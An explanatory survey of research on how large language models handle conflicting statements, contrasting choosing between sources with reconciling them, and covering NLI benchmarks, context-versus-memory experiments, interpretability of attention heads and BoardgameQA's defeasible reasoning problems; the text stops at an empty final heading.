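# How large language models handle conflicting statements: choosing between them or explaining how both can be true

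## What a conflict is, and two ways to handle it

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and writes text in answer to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. The statements a model receives often conflict with each other or with its training. For example, two web pages may give different dates for the same event, or a user's message may contradict something the model learned. Most research on these conflicts is about which statement a model accepts. A smaller and newer body of work is about whether a model can explain how both statements could be true.

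Most readers sense a conflict between "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day", because people who dislike something seldom buy it every day. One way to handle the conflict is arbitration, which means deciding which statement to accept and which to reject. A model that arbitrates might conclude that whoever reported the purchases made a mistake, or that Cassie likes coffee after all. The other way is reconciliation, which means finding an explanation under which both statements are true. Perhaps Cassie's daily chore is to buy coffee for her coworkers.

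The coffee example comes from *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026), which gives models the task of writing such explanations. The coworkers are only a hypothesis, since neither sentence mentions them, and Cassie may have changed her mind about coffee. A successful reconciliation shows only that both statements could be true together, so someone still has to check whether they are.

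### What counts as a contradiction

Two statements logically contradict each other when they cannot both be true under any circumstances. The logic textbook chapter *Recognizing Inconsistency and Contradiction* gives the example of one person saying that everyone left the room and another saying that a certain woman is still in it. At least one of them is wrong, and the chapter adds that both may be. Arbitration can therefore end in rejecting both statements, as when two web pages give different dates for a battle and the correct date is a third one.

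The coffee pair is not a logical contradiction, since the coworkers would make both sentences true. Many other pairs that people would call contradictory aren't logical contradictions either. In *Contradictoriness*, Feinmann (2023) argues that standard logical notions, such as falsehood in every possible world, are little help in characterising which sentences feel contradictory to a reader. Researchers in computational linguistics have mostly adopted a looser definition. Chan and colleagues use the one de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning proposed in 2008, which says that two sentences contradict each other when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". From here on, "contradiction" has this looser sense unless it is preceded by "logical".

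Under the logical definition, two statements conflict if they cannot both be true. Under the looser one, they conflict if they are unlikely to both be true, which depends on what else the reader knows. The two coffee sentences seem unlikely to both be true on their own, but not once the reader knows about the coworkers. No added fact can make both sides of a logical contradiction true, so the probability stays at zero.

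That difference makes apparent contradictions possible. An apparent contradiction is a pair of statements that readers take to conflict but that some further fact or reading would make compatible. It was reasonable for readers to expect one of the coffee sentences to be false given the information they had, so calling the contradiction "apparent" does not mean they were careless.

Researchers usually test whether a model recognises contradictions with a task called natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of about 570,000 such pairs. They showed paid workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked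 for three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption leaves both open.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

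Entailment in NLI is weaker than proof. Chan and colleagues use a common definition from 2009, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Bowman and colleagues gave their workers a stricter standard ("definitely" true), but it also relied on a human reader's judgment.

Whether people see a contradiction between two sentences depends on whether they assume that both describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences about a boat that sank, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they report the same sinking, but the right label is neutral if they report different ones. Neither assumption works as a general rule. Readers who never assume a shared event will find contradictions only between broad universal claims, while those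 who always assume one must say that "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event cannot be both. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided the problem by having every pair describe a single photograph. A model comparing two news articles has no such photograph, and concluding that they describe two different boats is already a simple way of reconciling them.

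Even with careful instructions, readers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Chan and colleagues took 275 pairs from an NLI collection in which 100 people had labelled each pair. "Contradiction" was the most common label for each of the 275, but no pair got it from all 100 annotators, and on average only 62% chose it. In one pair, the premise is "The National Football League semifinals are set" and the hypothesis is that some unnamed people "were unable to disclose when the dates would be set". Seventy annotators saw a contradiction. Chan and colleagues suggest that the other thirty may have thought of something like a confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that people are more likely to call a pair contradictory when they can't readily think of a scenario that reconciles the two statements, which would mean that the label depends partly on the reader's imagination.

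### Where the conflicting statements come from

A language model uses two sources of information. Its context is everything in the prompt: the user's message, the earlier conversation and any documents a search tool has fetched. Its memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is what it learned in training and holds in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts into three kinds by which of these sources the conflicting statements come from, and most later work has kept its terms.

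A context-memory conflict occurs when a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Experimenters often create one deliberately by stating in the prompt that "The capital of Poland is London" and then asking for the capital of Poland. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts of this form. They also describe a conflict that arises naturally. A model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final learned that Argentina's men are the world champions, but a prompt may now state that Spain beat Argentina in that final. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to these same two causes: false information in the prompt, and facts that change after training, in which case the prompt is right and the model's memory is out of date.

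An inter-context conflict is a disagreement between two or more texts in the same prompt. It has become common because many chatbots now search the web before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and the pages they fetch may disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected search results for 458 queries, one of which asked when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out. One page reported that the season premiered on April 4, 2017 and ended on May 30, while another gave May 30 as the release date. Whoever wrote the second page probably mistook the last episode for the first. That explains the disagreement but does not reconcile the two dates, since the season still did not come out on May 30. Explaining how an error arose supports arbitration because it gives a reason to reject one statement, whereas reconciliation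 must show how both can be true.

An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within what the model learned. A model might name one author when asked "Who wrote this novel?" and another when asked "This novel is the work of which writer?" Researchers detect such conflicts by paraphrasing a question and comparing the answers, according to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey by Siyi Liu and Dan Roth. Xu and colleagues list several causes, including errors and accidental associations in the training text, the sampling step by which a model picks its next word, and later attempts to edit single facts in a trained model. This kind of conflict has received the least attention. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable studies, one of which found that models are less certain about disputable facts than about settled ones.

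These three terms describe where a conflict occurs, but not how to handle it. Two coffee sentences typed into a chatbot create an inter-context conflict, as do the two *Prison Break* pages, but reconciliation suits the coffee sentences and arbitration suits the dates. Sometimes the right approach depends only on the wording. A model that learned "Argentina are the world champions" has to discard that statement because it became false when Spain won the 2026 final, whereas "Argentina became world champions in 2022" is still true and consistent with Spain's win.

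### Finding an explanation and supplying one

Reconciliation covers two different tasks. In one, the explanation is already in the text and the model has to find it. Cattan and colleagues give the query "When did Toyota first come?", for which the short previews on Google's results page gave several years, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events in the company's history, such as the start of particular divisions and the release of its first cars. A model given the full articles can match each year to its event and report them all.

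*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes similar cases from medicine. Two lines of reasoning about one patient end in different diagnoses, and clinicians have marked both as correct because one names a broad syndrome and the other a specific pathogen that falls under it. The reader only has to notice that the diagnoses describe the same illness at different levels of detail. The paper also uses documents about different people or things that share a name, where the apparent conflict disappears once the reader tells the namesakes apart.

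In the other job, nobody has stated the explanation, so the model must supply it. The coffee pair is an example, because neither sentence mentions the coworkers.

The two jobs need different tests. When the text states an explanation, a scorer can mark an answer right or wrong by checking, for example, whether the Toyota articles link 1937 to a certain event. When the explanation is unstated, there is usually no single right answer. Cassie might buy the coffee for her coworkers, for her husband or to stock a café, and a scorer who accepts one of these explanations has no reason to reject the others. The scorer can still check whether the explanation, if true, would allow both statements to be true, and Chan and colleagues based their scoring on this.

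A model given only Google's previews sees three years without explanation and has to guess at the events behind them, while a model given the full articles has to find the explanation by reading. For this reason, Cattan and colleagues stopped using the previews and extracted passages from the full pages. A model may also remember Toyota's history from its training, in which case it neither finds the explanation in the prompt nor invents it. This is hard to rule out in tests that use well-known facts, but a test about an invented Cassie avoids the problem because there is no history to remember.

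### Three hard cases

For some pairs of statements, no additional fact can make both true. Suppose that "Everyone left the room" and "She is still in the room" concern the same room and the same moment, and that "everyone" includes her. If she went out and came back, she is not *still* there. If she hid behind the curtain, not everyone left. Each explanation keeps one statement by rejecting the other, which amounts to arbitration. A model that answers such a pair with a reconciling story has made a mistake, however plausible the story sounds. Both statements can be true only if "everyone" means "everyone else", and that reading changes what the speaker claimed instead of adding a fact to it.

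Sometimes, though, whether two statements conflict depends on how one of them is read. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, give the premise "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple". Of nine crowdworkers who labelled the pair, five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the premise was rewritten to say that John and Anna are married to each other, all nine saw a contradiction, and when it was rewritten to say only that both are married, none did. Across the ambiguous sentences tested, agreement among workers rose from 0.12 on the originals to 0.67 on the rewritten versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from workers reading the same sentence differently.

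The married pair is an apparent contradiction because the definition allows a conflict to be resolved by another reading of the words as well as by a further fact. The coffee sentences mean just what they seem to mean, and only a fact about Cassie's life is missing. But a reader who took "married" in the right sense would never have seen a conflict in the sentences about John and Anna.

A reader can stretch words too far to make two statements agree. Chan and colleagues discuss a premise in which someone donates "a lot not everything but a lot of the material" and a hypothesis that he donates all of it. Of 100 annotators, 89 called this a contradiction. Chan and colleagues say that "all of the material" could mean all that the donor had, even though it was less than the recipients needed. That reading makes both sentences true, but few speakers would mean it, and a model that reads other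 people's words so generously could reconcile almost anything.

A conflict of values raises a different difficulty. Yang and colleagues use two texts on whether social media companies should verify their users' identities, one of which puts safety first and the other privacy. It is not clear what it would mean for "they should" and "they should not" both to be true. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) study questions of this type in *MILLSTONE* and define them as matters of opinion with no objectively right or wrong answer. By that definition, there is no fact for arbitration to rely on either. They asked leading models about 107 contentious issues and found that on many of them the models changed sides depending on the arguments in the prompt, so a verdict reached this way depends on which documents the search tool happened to fetch.

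But some of what the two camps say about identity checks is compatible. Checks may well deter abuse and also expose people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Cattan and colleagues offer a practical test, which is whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. One person can accept both claims about the effects of identity checks, but can't consistently accept both recommendations. The two camps still disagree about how much each effect matters.

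When a dispute cannot be settled, a model can respond in a third way, by reporting who holds which view and why, without taking a side. The statements "one author favours identity checks" and "another author opposes them" can both be true, because they describe what each author thinks. The recommendations themselves still conflict, and reporting them does not imply otherwise. Chan and colleagues exclude clashes of opinion from their task.

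Researchers disagree about how widely models should use this response. Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary when opinions differ or when research on a factual question is divided, such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) go further. When a prompt contradicts a model's memory, even on a plain matter of fact, they want the model to notice the conflict, locate it and give both answers so that the user can decide, because they think a model should not rely on either source alone. This policy protects users from a model that is confidently wrong, but it also leaves them to choose between answers when the evidence already shows which is correct. Someone who asks when *Prison Break* returned does not need May 30 as a second option, and Cattan and colleagues would have the model leave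 it out.

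## Choosing between the prompt and the model's memory

Researchers study context-memory conflicts by asking a model each question at least twice, once with no documents, to learn what it answers from memory, and once with a text that contradicts that answer. They then count how often the answer changes. Nearly all of these tests measure arbitration, meaning which of the two answers the model gives, and give no credit for explaining how both could be true.

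### Building a test

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a careful version of the procedure in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. One of their questions was "What is the capital of Kingdom of France?"

1. They ask the model without giving it any documents. It answers "Paris" and writes a short passage in support, which mentions the city's central location and its long history as a royal centre. The experimenters record both.
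2. They choose a rival answer of the same type. In this case it is Néma, a town in Mauritania.
3. They have ChatGPT write a passage in favour of the rival. The passage states that the French government's website lists Néma as the capital and that the royal palace stands there.
4. They check the material. An NLI model confirms that each passage entails its answer. The model under test then answers the question again with its own Paris passage in the prompt, and if it no longer answers "Paris", the experimenters drop the question.
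5. They show the model the Néma passage, ask the question once more, and offer three options: Paris, Néma or "Uncertain".

The check in step 4 matters because a model may have no firm memory to contradict. On simple factual questions, Llama 2 70B changed its answer 2.3% of the time when shown its own supporting passage, and Vicuna-33B 16.6% of the time.

The usual score is the memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, defined as

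memorization ratio = *m* / (*m* + *c*)

where *m* is the number of times the model gives the answer from memory and *c* the number of times it gives the answer in the passage. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gives the remembered answer 20 times, the passage's answer 60 times and some third answer 20 times. Its ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The third answers drop out of the formula, so a low ratio doesn't guarantee that the model read the passage correctly.

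### From swapped names to real documents

The experiments published between 2021 and 2024 used models that are now obsolete, so their numbers are only of historical interest. The experiments are still worth knowing because the conclusion changed each time researchers changed the text that contradicted the model's memory.

Longpre and colleagues altered existing passages by replacing the right answer with another name. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". They gave these passages to T5, an early language model from Google, and kept only the questions that it answered correctly from the unaltered passage. A T5 trained on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google, rarely gave the swapped-in name in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a T5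 trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%. Many of the other answers were strange. When a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

Much of this reliance on memory came from training, when a search tool had often supplied passages that lacked the answer. The less relevant those passages were, the more the model later ignored what it was given. Longpre and colleagues largely removed this reliance by adding swapped passages to the training data. The memorization ratio on questions from the training set fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7 points. Supplying more documents also reduced the reliance on memory but did not eliminate it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported that between 2% and 15% of answers still came from memory after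 the experimenters had altered every passage in the prompt.

Xie and colleagues objected that swapping a name leaves a passage incoherent. One of their examples reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which was reasonable because the rest of the sentence describes Washington. When passages were written from scratch, like the one about Néma, the models usually gave the prompt's answer instead. With two invented passages in the prompt and none supporting the remembered answer, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%.

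The ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4% when the prompt contained one passage supporting each side. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and they found it strongest for well-known subjects. The name is a little harsh, because someone who already has reason to think that Paris is the capital, and then reads one source for Paris and one for Néma, should stay with Paris. The experiment does show that a model that accepts a false document when it is the only one in the prompt may keep its remembered answer when a second document supports that answer.

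*ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with about 7.5 million pairs of claims and passages built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. All twelve models had memorization ratios below 50% when the only passage contradicted what they remembered. Some passages were plainly false, some gave a fact with a later date, and some described a different person with the same name. Models kept their remembered answer most often when the passage was plainly false. For Llama 2 70B, the ratio was 9.45% for falsehoods, 7.77% for later-dated facts and 3.73% for namesakes.

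In most of these tests, the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, so a model that adopted the document's answer got the question wrong. But people usually give a model a search tool to correct memory that is wrong or out of date. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this case by collecting questions that models got wrong from memory and giving them real passages containing the right answer. For example, one model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the passage gave the disease as cholera.

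The three models that Kortukov and colleagues report in most detail rarely kept their wrong answers, doing so in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases across six collections of questions. Misreading the prompt was a much more common cause of error. On average, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer 77.0% of the time, switched to a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time, and kept its old answer 1.6% of the time.

In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer despite the passage, that answer often appeared somewhere in the passage. For example, a model that remembered Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show read that Coldplay had headlined it with Beyoncé as a guest. To test whether the name's presence mattered, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On one dataset, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama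 2 7B kept from 0.4% to 12.0%. A remembered answer apparently becomes harder to displace when the prompt repeats it, even where it has no bearing on the question.

### What the task requires

All of these experiments asked models to answer questions from a passage. Other tasks require a model to use its memory, such as checking a claim or comparing a new paper with what was known before. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflicting facts the same and changed the task. They started from questions with two documented answers, identified the answer each model gave consistently, and then wrote passages that agreed with it, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and an absurd one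 to a dance party.

Conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, but it greatly reduced accuracy when the task required knowledge. When GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, was told to answer from memory and ignore the passage, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage matched its memory, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the contradiction was absurd. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate with absurd passages than with ones that matched its memory.

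GPT-5.2 thus used its memory when told to use the passage, and the passage when told to use its memory. A single memorization ratio can't capture this, because the same ratio may be good for one task and bad for another. The effect of the usual remedies also depends on the task. Adding an explanation of why the passage disagrees with the model's answer made models rely more on the passage, which helped when they were supposed to follow it and hurt when they weren't. Repeating the passage several times worked about as well as the explanation when models were supposed to follow the passage, and distracted them less when they weren't.

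Sun and colleagues found the same problem in LLM judges, language models that score the output of other models. One passage claimed that most toothaches can be treated at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether treatment at home is possible, the reference answer was "Yes", and the model under test repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the response with the reference answer. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 among the humans.

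### Size, wording and training

Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as one placing Poland's capital in London, to find which properties of a model predict whether it answers from the prompt or from memory. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets about authors, athletes, companies and languages. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, and the correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.53 across all topics.

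Su and colleagues had reported the opposite, that larger models in a family more readily accept the prompt's claim over their own memory. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Su and colleagues used fluent passages and only questions that a model could already answer. Fouilhé and colleagues mostly used a single plain sentence, and their questions included facts that the smaller models had never learned. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name any book's author even without a conflict, so they had no remembered answer for the prompt to contradict. Xie and colleagues had also found larger models more resistant to clumsily altered passages, and suggested that such models are better at detecting incoherence.

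A fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) in support of the false claim made the prompt's answer more likely in all 31 models. Other effects were less regular:

- **Familiarity.** In 17 of the 31 models, countries that people write about often were clearly more resistant to a false capital. The pattern was absent from Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested.
- **Padding.** Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model. In some other families the same kind of padding lowered it, by as much as 39 points.
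- **Phrasing.** Asking outright for the capital, or having the model complete a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of...", changed the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B.

Because the results vary so much, a claim that a model relies on its memory means little without the exact prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

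Their study also includes Mistral's Ministral-3 models, which come in a base version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained to reason. Compared with the base version, instruction training raised the rate of remembered answers by 20.9 points, while reasoning training lowered it by 5.0. On capitals, instruction training raised the rate by 41.4 points and reasoning training lowered it by 13.8. In the Qwen3 family, by contrast, the post-trained models relied on memory less than their base versions did.

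These figures are weak evidence about thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Fouilhé and colleagues classified a response from its first ten tokens or from the probabilities of the two answers, so their measurements exclude any chain of reasoning. Sun and colleagues did require an explanation before each choice, and plausible distractors still misled GPT-5.2 in most cases. Writing an explanation first is evidently not enough to prevent such errors, although a required explanation may differ from the longer reasoning in thinking mode.

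### Inside the model

Researchers can also inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to find the point at which one answer overtakes the other. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each adding to the result of the one before. A technique called the logit lens converts the result of an intermediate layer into a prediction, as though the model had stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to compare the probabilities of the remembered capital and the capital in the prompt. In every family of models they tested, the two probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the layers.

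Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the position the model is processing. Context heads make the answer in the prompt more likely, while memory heads make the remembered answer more likely. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Jin and others that identifies both kinds and then disables or alters the ones that cause the conflict. This should allow an engineer to make a model rely more or less on the documents it is given.

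Labels such as "memory head" are less reliable than they sound. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li, Chen and Tong showed in 2025 that a head can switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, and that the effect of altering several heads together is not the sum of their separate effects. A head's contribution depends on the whole prompt, so the label describes only what the head did on the prompts researchers used. Permanently disabling a head may therefore remove something useful for other prompts.

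Intra-memory conflicts need a different experiment, because no text in the prompt contradicts the model. Su and colleagues created such conflicts by continuing to train models on a mixture of true and contradictory passages. When a third of the passages were contradictory, Mistral-7B gave its original answers 37.6% less often. A correct document in the prompt restored its performance, so the training had impaired the model's recall rather than its ability to read.

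*Where Knowledge Collides* locates the conflict more precisely. The researchers invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies for each, differing in one detail, such as the university attended. They trained one copy of a model on both biographies and another on only one per person, then compared the copies layer by layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty rose at the same pace in both copies until about layer 40. After that, it kept rising in the copy trained on one biography per person but fell in the copy trained on both. The conflict also appeared in the last few layers of the other three models tested.

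The experimenters then strengthened the heads that favoured one university, which switched the answer to that university in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The same method worked in 48% to 78% of conflicts based on real facts. Real facts appear in many places in the original training data, and fewer heads were specialised for just one of the two answers. The experimenters also didn't find a common mechanism for all conflicts. Heads that were important in at least half of the invented cases could switch at most 29% of the answers about real facts.

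*Where Knowledge Collides* suggests instead that a separate group of components retrieves each fact, and that the model gives whichever answer the prompt activates more strongly. The evidence is incomplete, since the experiments altered only attention heads and the simple search for a common mechanism may have missed one. If the suggestion is right, the model's answer need not be the one with the better evidence.

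### Noticing the conflict and giving both answers

Wang and colleagues want a model to notice a conflict, locate it and give both answers, and they tested each of these separately. With the passage about Néma, locating the conflict would mean recognising that it concerns the capital and not, say, the number of museums. The tests covered 9,083 subjects from 20 fields and used passages altered by swapping names.

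In the first test, GPT-3.5 was given one passage at a time and had to say whether it conflicted with the model's memory. With a plain prompt, it almost never raised a false alarm but detected only 14% of the conflicts. When it had to reason step by step, it detected 64%. The second test was harder, because it added a question about the passage and the model had to say whether the conflict affected the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed conflicts and false alarms lower the score, the best prompting method scored 0.62, compared with 0.80 for the best method on the first test.

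The third test asked the model for two answers, one from the passage and one from its own knowledge. With only that instruction, GPT-3.5 got both right 3% of the time, mostly because it gave just one answer. The best prompt raised this to 57%. GPT-4 rose from 6% to 66% when the prompt had it write down relevant knowledge first. Both models are old, and the low starting figures partly reflect a habit of giving one answer, which better instructions could change. Still, the tests show that noticing a conflict and reporting it are separate skills, since a model may have both answers available and give only one without mentioning the other.

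Even a model that reports both Paris and Néma has not reconciled them, and in this case there is no true explanation to find.

### Conflicts that do have an explanation

When a program swaps one name for another, the original and altered statements are seldom both true. The sentence about Taiwan is false because a program inserted the name, although it does not logically contradict the sentence about Germany, since a country can declare war on two enemies on the same day. A model that reconciled the two sentences by describing a second declaration of war would be inventing history and should get no credit on the test.

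Experimenters also tend to remove pairs of statements that can both be true. Fouilhé and colleagues omitted prompts in which the rival city was also a correct capital of the country. Kortukov and colleagues filtered out remembered answers that were too broad or that were one of several correct answers. Wang and colleagues say their method fails when, for instance, several people hold the title of "chief scientist". Their human checkers found a perfectly clear conflict in only 83.5% of the items for the second test. Removing such items makes sense for measuring how models choose between conflicting statements, but it means these tests seldom include a conflict that the model should explain.

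As a control, Longpre and colleagues included pairs of statements that were easy to reconcile. They replaced a name with another name for the same person, so that Simon Peter guarded the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter, and accepted either name as correct. Even so, on questions it had answered correctly before the change, T5 gave neither name at least 15% of the time. T5 is a small, old model, but the result shows that a difference in wording alone could lead it to a wrong answer.

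ConflictBank contains many more pairs of statements that could both be true, but it scores them like its other pairs. In one example, the familiar fact is that Elon Musk runs Tesla, and the conflicting passage describes him as chief executive of Google in 2035. In another, the familiar fact is that Musk studied at the University of Pennsylvania, and the passage describes a different man of the same name who studied at Carnegie Mellon. The test question leaves out the date or the description, and the model's choice among four options counts as a point for memory or for the passage.

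Su and colleagues then added the missing detail, either the year or a description of the person, to the question. The memorization ratio of Llama 3 70B fell from 67.52% to 8.31%. They take this as a sign that models give a passage more weight when the text is specific. But a question about Google's chief executive in 2035 differs from one about Musk's present job, and only the passage contains the answer. The model may have changed its answer simply because the conflict was gone, without giving the passage any more weight.

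Yang and colleagues later used some of ConflictBank's dated items in a test with a different aim. They classify a conflict as temporal if every text is true at its own time, and as misinformation if some text is wrong. For people who share a name, Yang and colleagues want a model to present each person fairly and not neglect the less famous one. By that standard, either answer that ConflictBank counts in the Musk example would be incomplete. Their rule for dates doesn't quite fit ConflictBank, though, because its future facts are invented, so "true in 2035" can only mean true in the passage's story.

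Two of Sun and colleagues' tasks come closer to requiring an explanation. In one, the model has to combine its memory with a contradicting passage; in the other, it receives a passage for each side. In both tasks, it should acknowledge that either answer is possible and explain why they differ. With two passages, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd. It is reasonable to expect a model to treat both answers as possible when they are serious theories about the grooves on Phobos, but not when one of them attributes the grooves to a dance party. The score also depends on which of four answer options the model selects, so a model can score well even if its explanation is bad.

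## Choosing by stated rules of priority

Experimenters who study context-memory conflicts seldom tell the model which source to prefer. In another group of tests, the prompt ranks the conflicting information, and the model has to work out which conclusion follows from that ranking. The model still has to choose, but it does not have to find its own criterion.

### Withdrawing a conclusion without rejecting a rule

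Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *BoardgameQA*, wrote such problems as defeasible theories. A defeasible theory has three parts: a set of facts, a set of rules, and a set of priorities, each of which ranks one rule above another. The conclusion of a rule holds by default, and a reader withdraws it if a higher-ranked rule supports the opposite. Their introductory example is about a penguin:

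- Fact: Tweety is a penguin.
- Rule 1: Penguins are birds.
- Rule 2: Birds fly.
- Rule 3: Penguins do not fly.
- Priority: Rule 3 ranks above Rule 2.

Rule 1 implies that Tweety is a bird, and Rule 2 implies that Tweety flies. Rule 3 implies that Tweety does not fly. Rule 3 ranks above Rule 2, so Tweety does not fly.

In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added, but a defeasible conclusion may not. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird should expect it to fly, but should no longer expect this after learning that Tweety is a penguin.

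Rule 2, "Birds fly," remains in the theory and still supports the conclusion that a sparrow flies. The priority settles the conflict between the two conclusions about Tweety, and the reader withdraws only the conclusion that Tweety flies. In the tests about Paris and Néma, by contrast, accepting one capital meant rejecting the other statement outright. All three rules can be true together if Rule 2 is read as a default, meaning that birds normally fly. If it meant that every bird flies, it could not be true alongside the other rules and the fact about Tweety.

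Kazemi and colleagues also had practical conflicts in mind, where a priority could reflect the credibility of a website or the date of a report, with newer information overriding older. They made two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the facts never contradict each other and always outrank anything derived from the rules. The second is that whenever two rules lead to opposite conclusions, the theory contains a priority that decides between them. Every conflict in these problems therefore has a definite winner, but conflicts between pages from a web search often don't.

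### A frog, a lion and a power plant

BoardgameQA is a collection of such problems, written as descriptions of a board game that animals play. In one of them, the dog has $3, the lion has $48, and the frog has $81 and a knife. Two of the rules conflict:

- R1: If the frog has more money than the lion and the dog combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's green fields.
- R2: If an animal attacks the cat's green fields, it does not build a power plant near them.

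R2 ranks above R1. The question is whether the frog builds the power plant.

The lion and the dog have $51 between them, which is less than the frog's $81, so R1 applies. R2 has priority over R1, but it applies only if the frog attacks the cat's fields, and nothing in the problem shows that it does. R1 therefore stands, and the frog builds the power plant. A model that used only the ranking would pick R2 and get the wrong answer. The knife is an irrelevant detail included as a distraction.

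Each problem has one of three labels. The frog problem is "proved", because the theory supports the statement in the question. If the frog also attacked the cat's fields, R2 would apply and the label would be "disproved". If the frog had only $50, neither rule would apply and the label would be "unknown".

The problem treats missing information in two ways, which may seem odd. R2 is set aside because there is no evidence that the frog attacked the fields, so the answer is "yes". But when no rule supports building the power plant, the answer is "unknown" rather than "no". Someone who reasoned that the frog might have attacked the fields without anyone mentioning it would answer "unknown" to the original problem, which counts as wrong on the test.

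Kazemi and colleagues distinguish two types of conflict between a rule that supports the correct answer and a rule that supports the opposite. In a Type 1 conflict, the rule supporting the correct answer has the higher rank, so once its conditions hold, the solver can ignore the other rule. In a Type 2 conflict, the opposing rule has the higher rank but its conditions do not hold, and the solver has to establish that before relying on the lower-ranked rule. The Tweety problem is Type 1, and the frog problem is Type 2.

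A program generates the problems by working backwards from the answer:

1. It picks a statement to prove, such as that the dog does not attack the lion's fields.
2. It writes a rule that has this statement as its conclusion. The conditions of the rule become new statements to prove.
3. A weighted coin flip decides whether to add a conflict. If so, the program writes another rule with the opposite conclusion.
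4. A further coin flip decides which rule ranks higher. If the opposing rule does, the program leaves at least one of its conditions unsupported so that the rule never applies.
5. It repeats these steps for each condition until the proof has the intended number of steps, which Kazemi and colleagues call its depth. The remaining conditions become the facts.
6. It turns everything into English with sentence templates.

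The program makes a "disproved" problem by negating the question. It makes an "unknown" one by changing facts, rules or priorities at random until a logic solver finds that neither answer follows.

Some rules also require knowledge that the problem leaves out. The given fact may be that the dog is in Montreal, while the rule applies to animals in Canada, or a rule may depend on whether a ball fits in a box of a certain size. BoardgameQA scores therefore reflect general knowledge and arithmetic as well as how a model handles conflicts, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model misapplied a priority.

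### From weak scores to more than 90%

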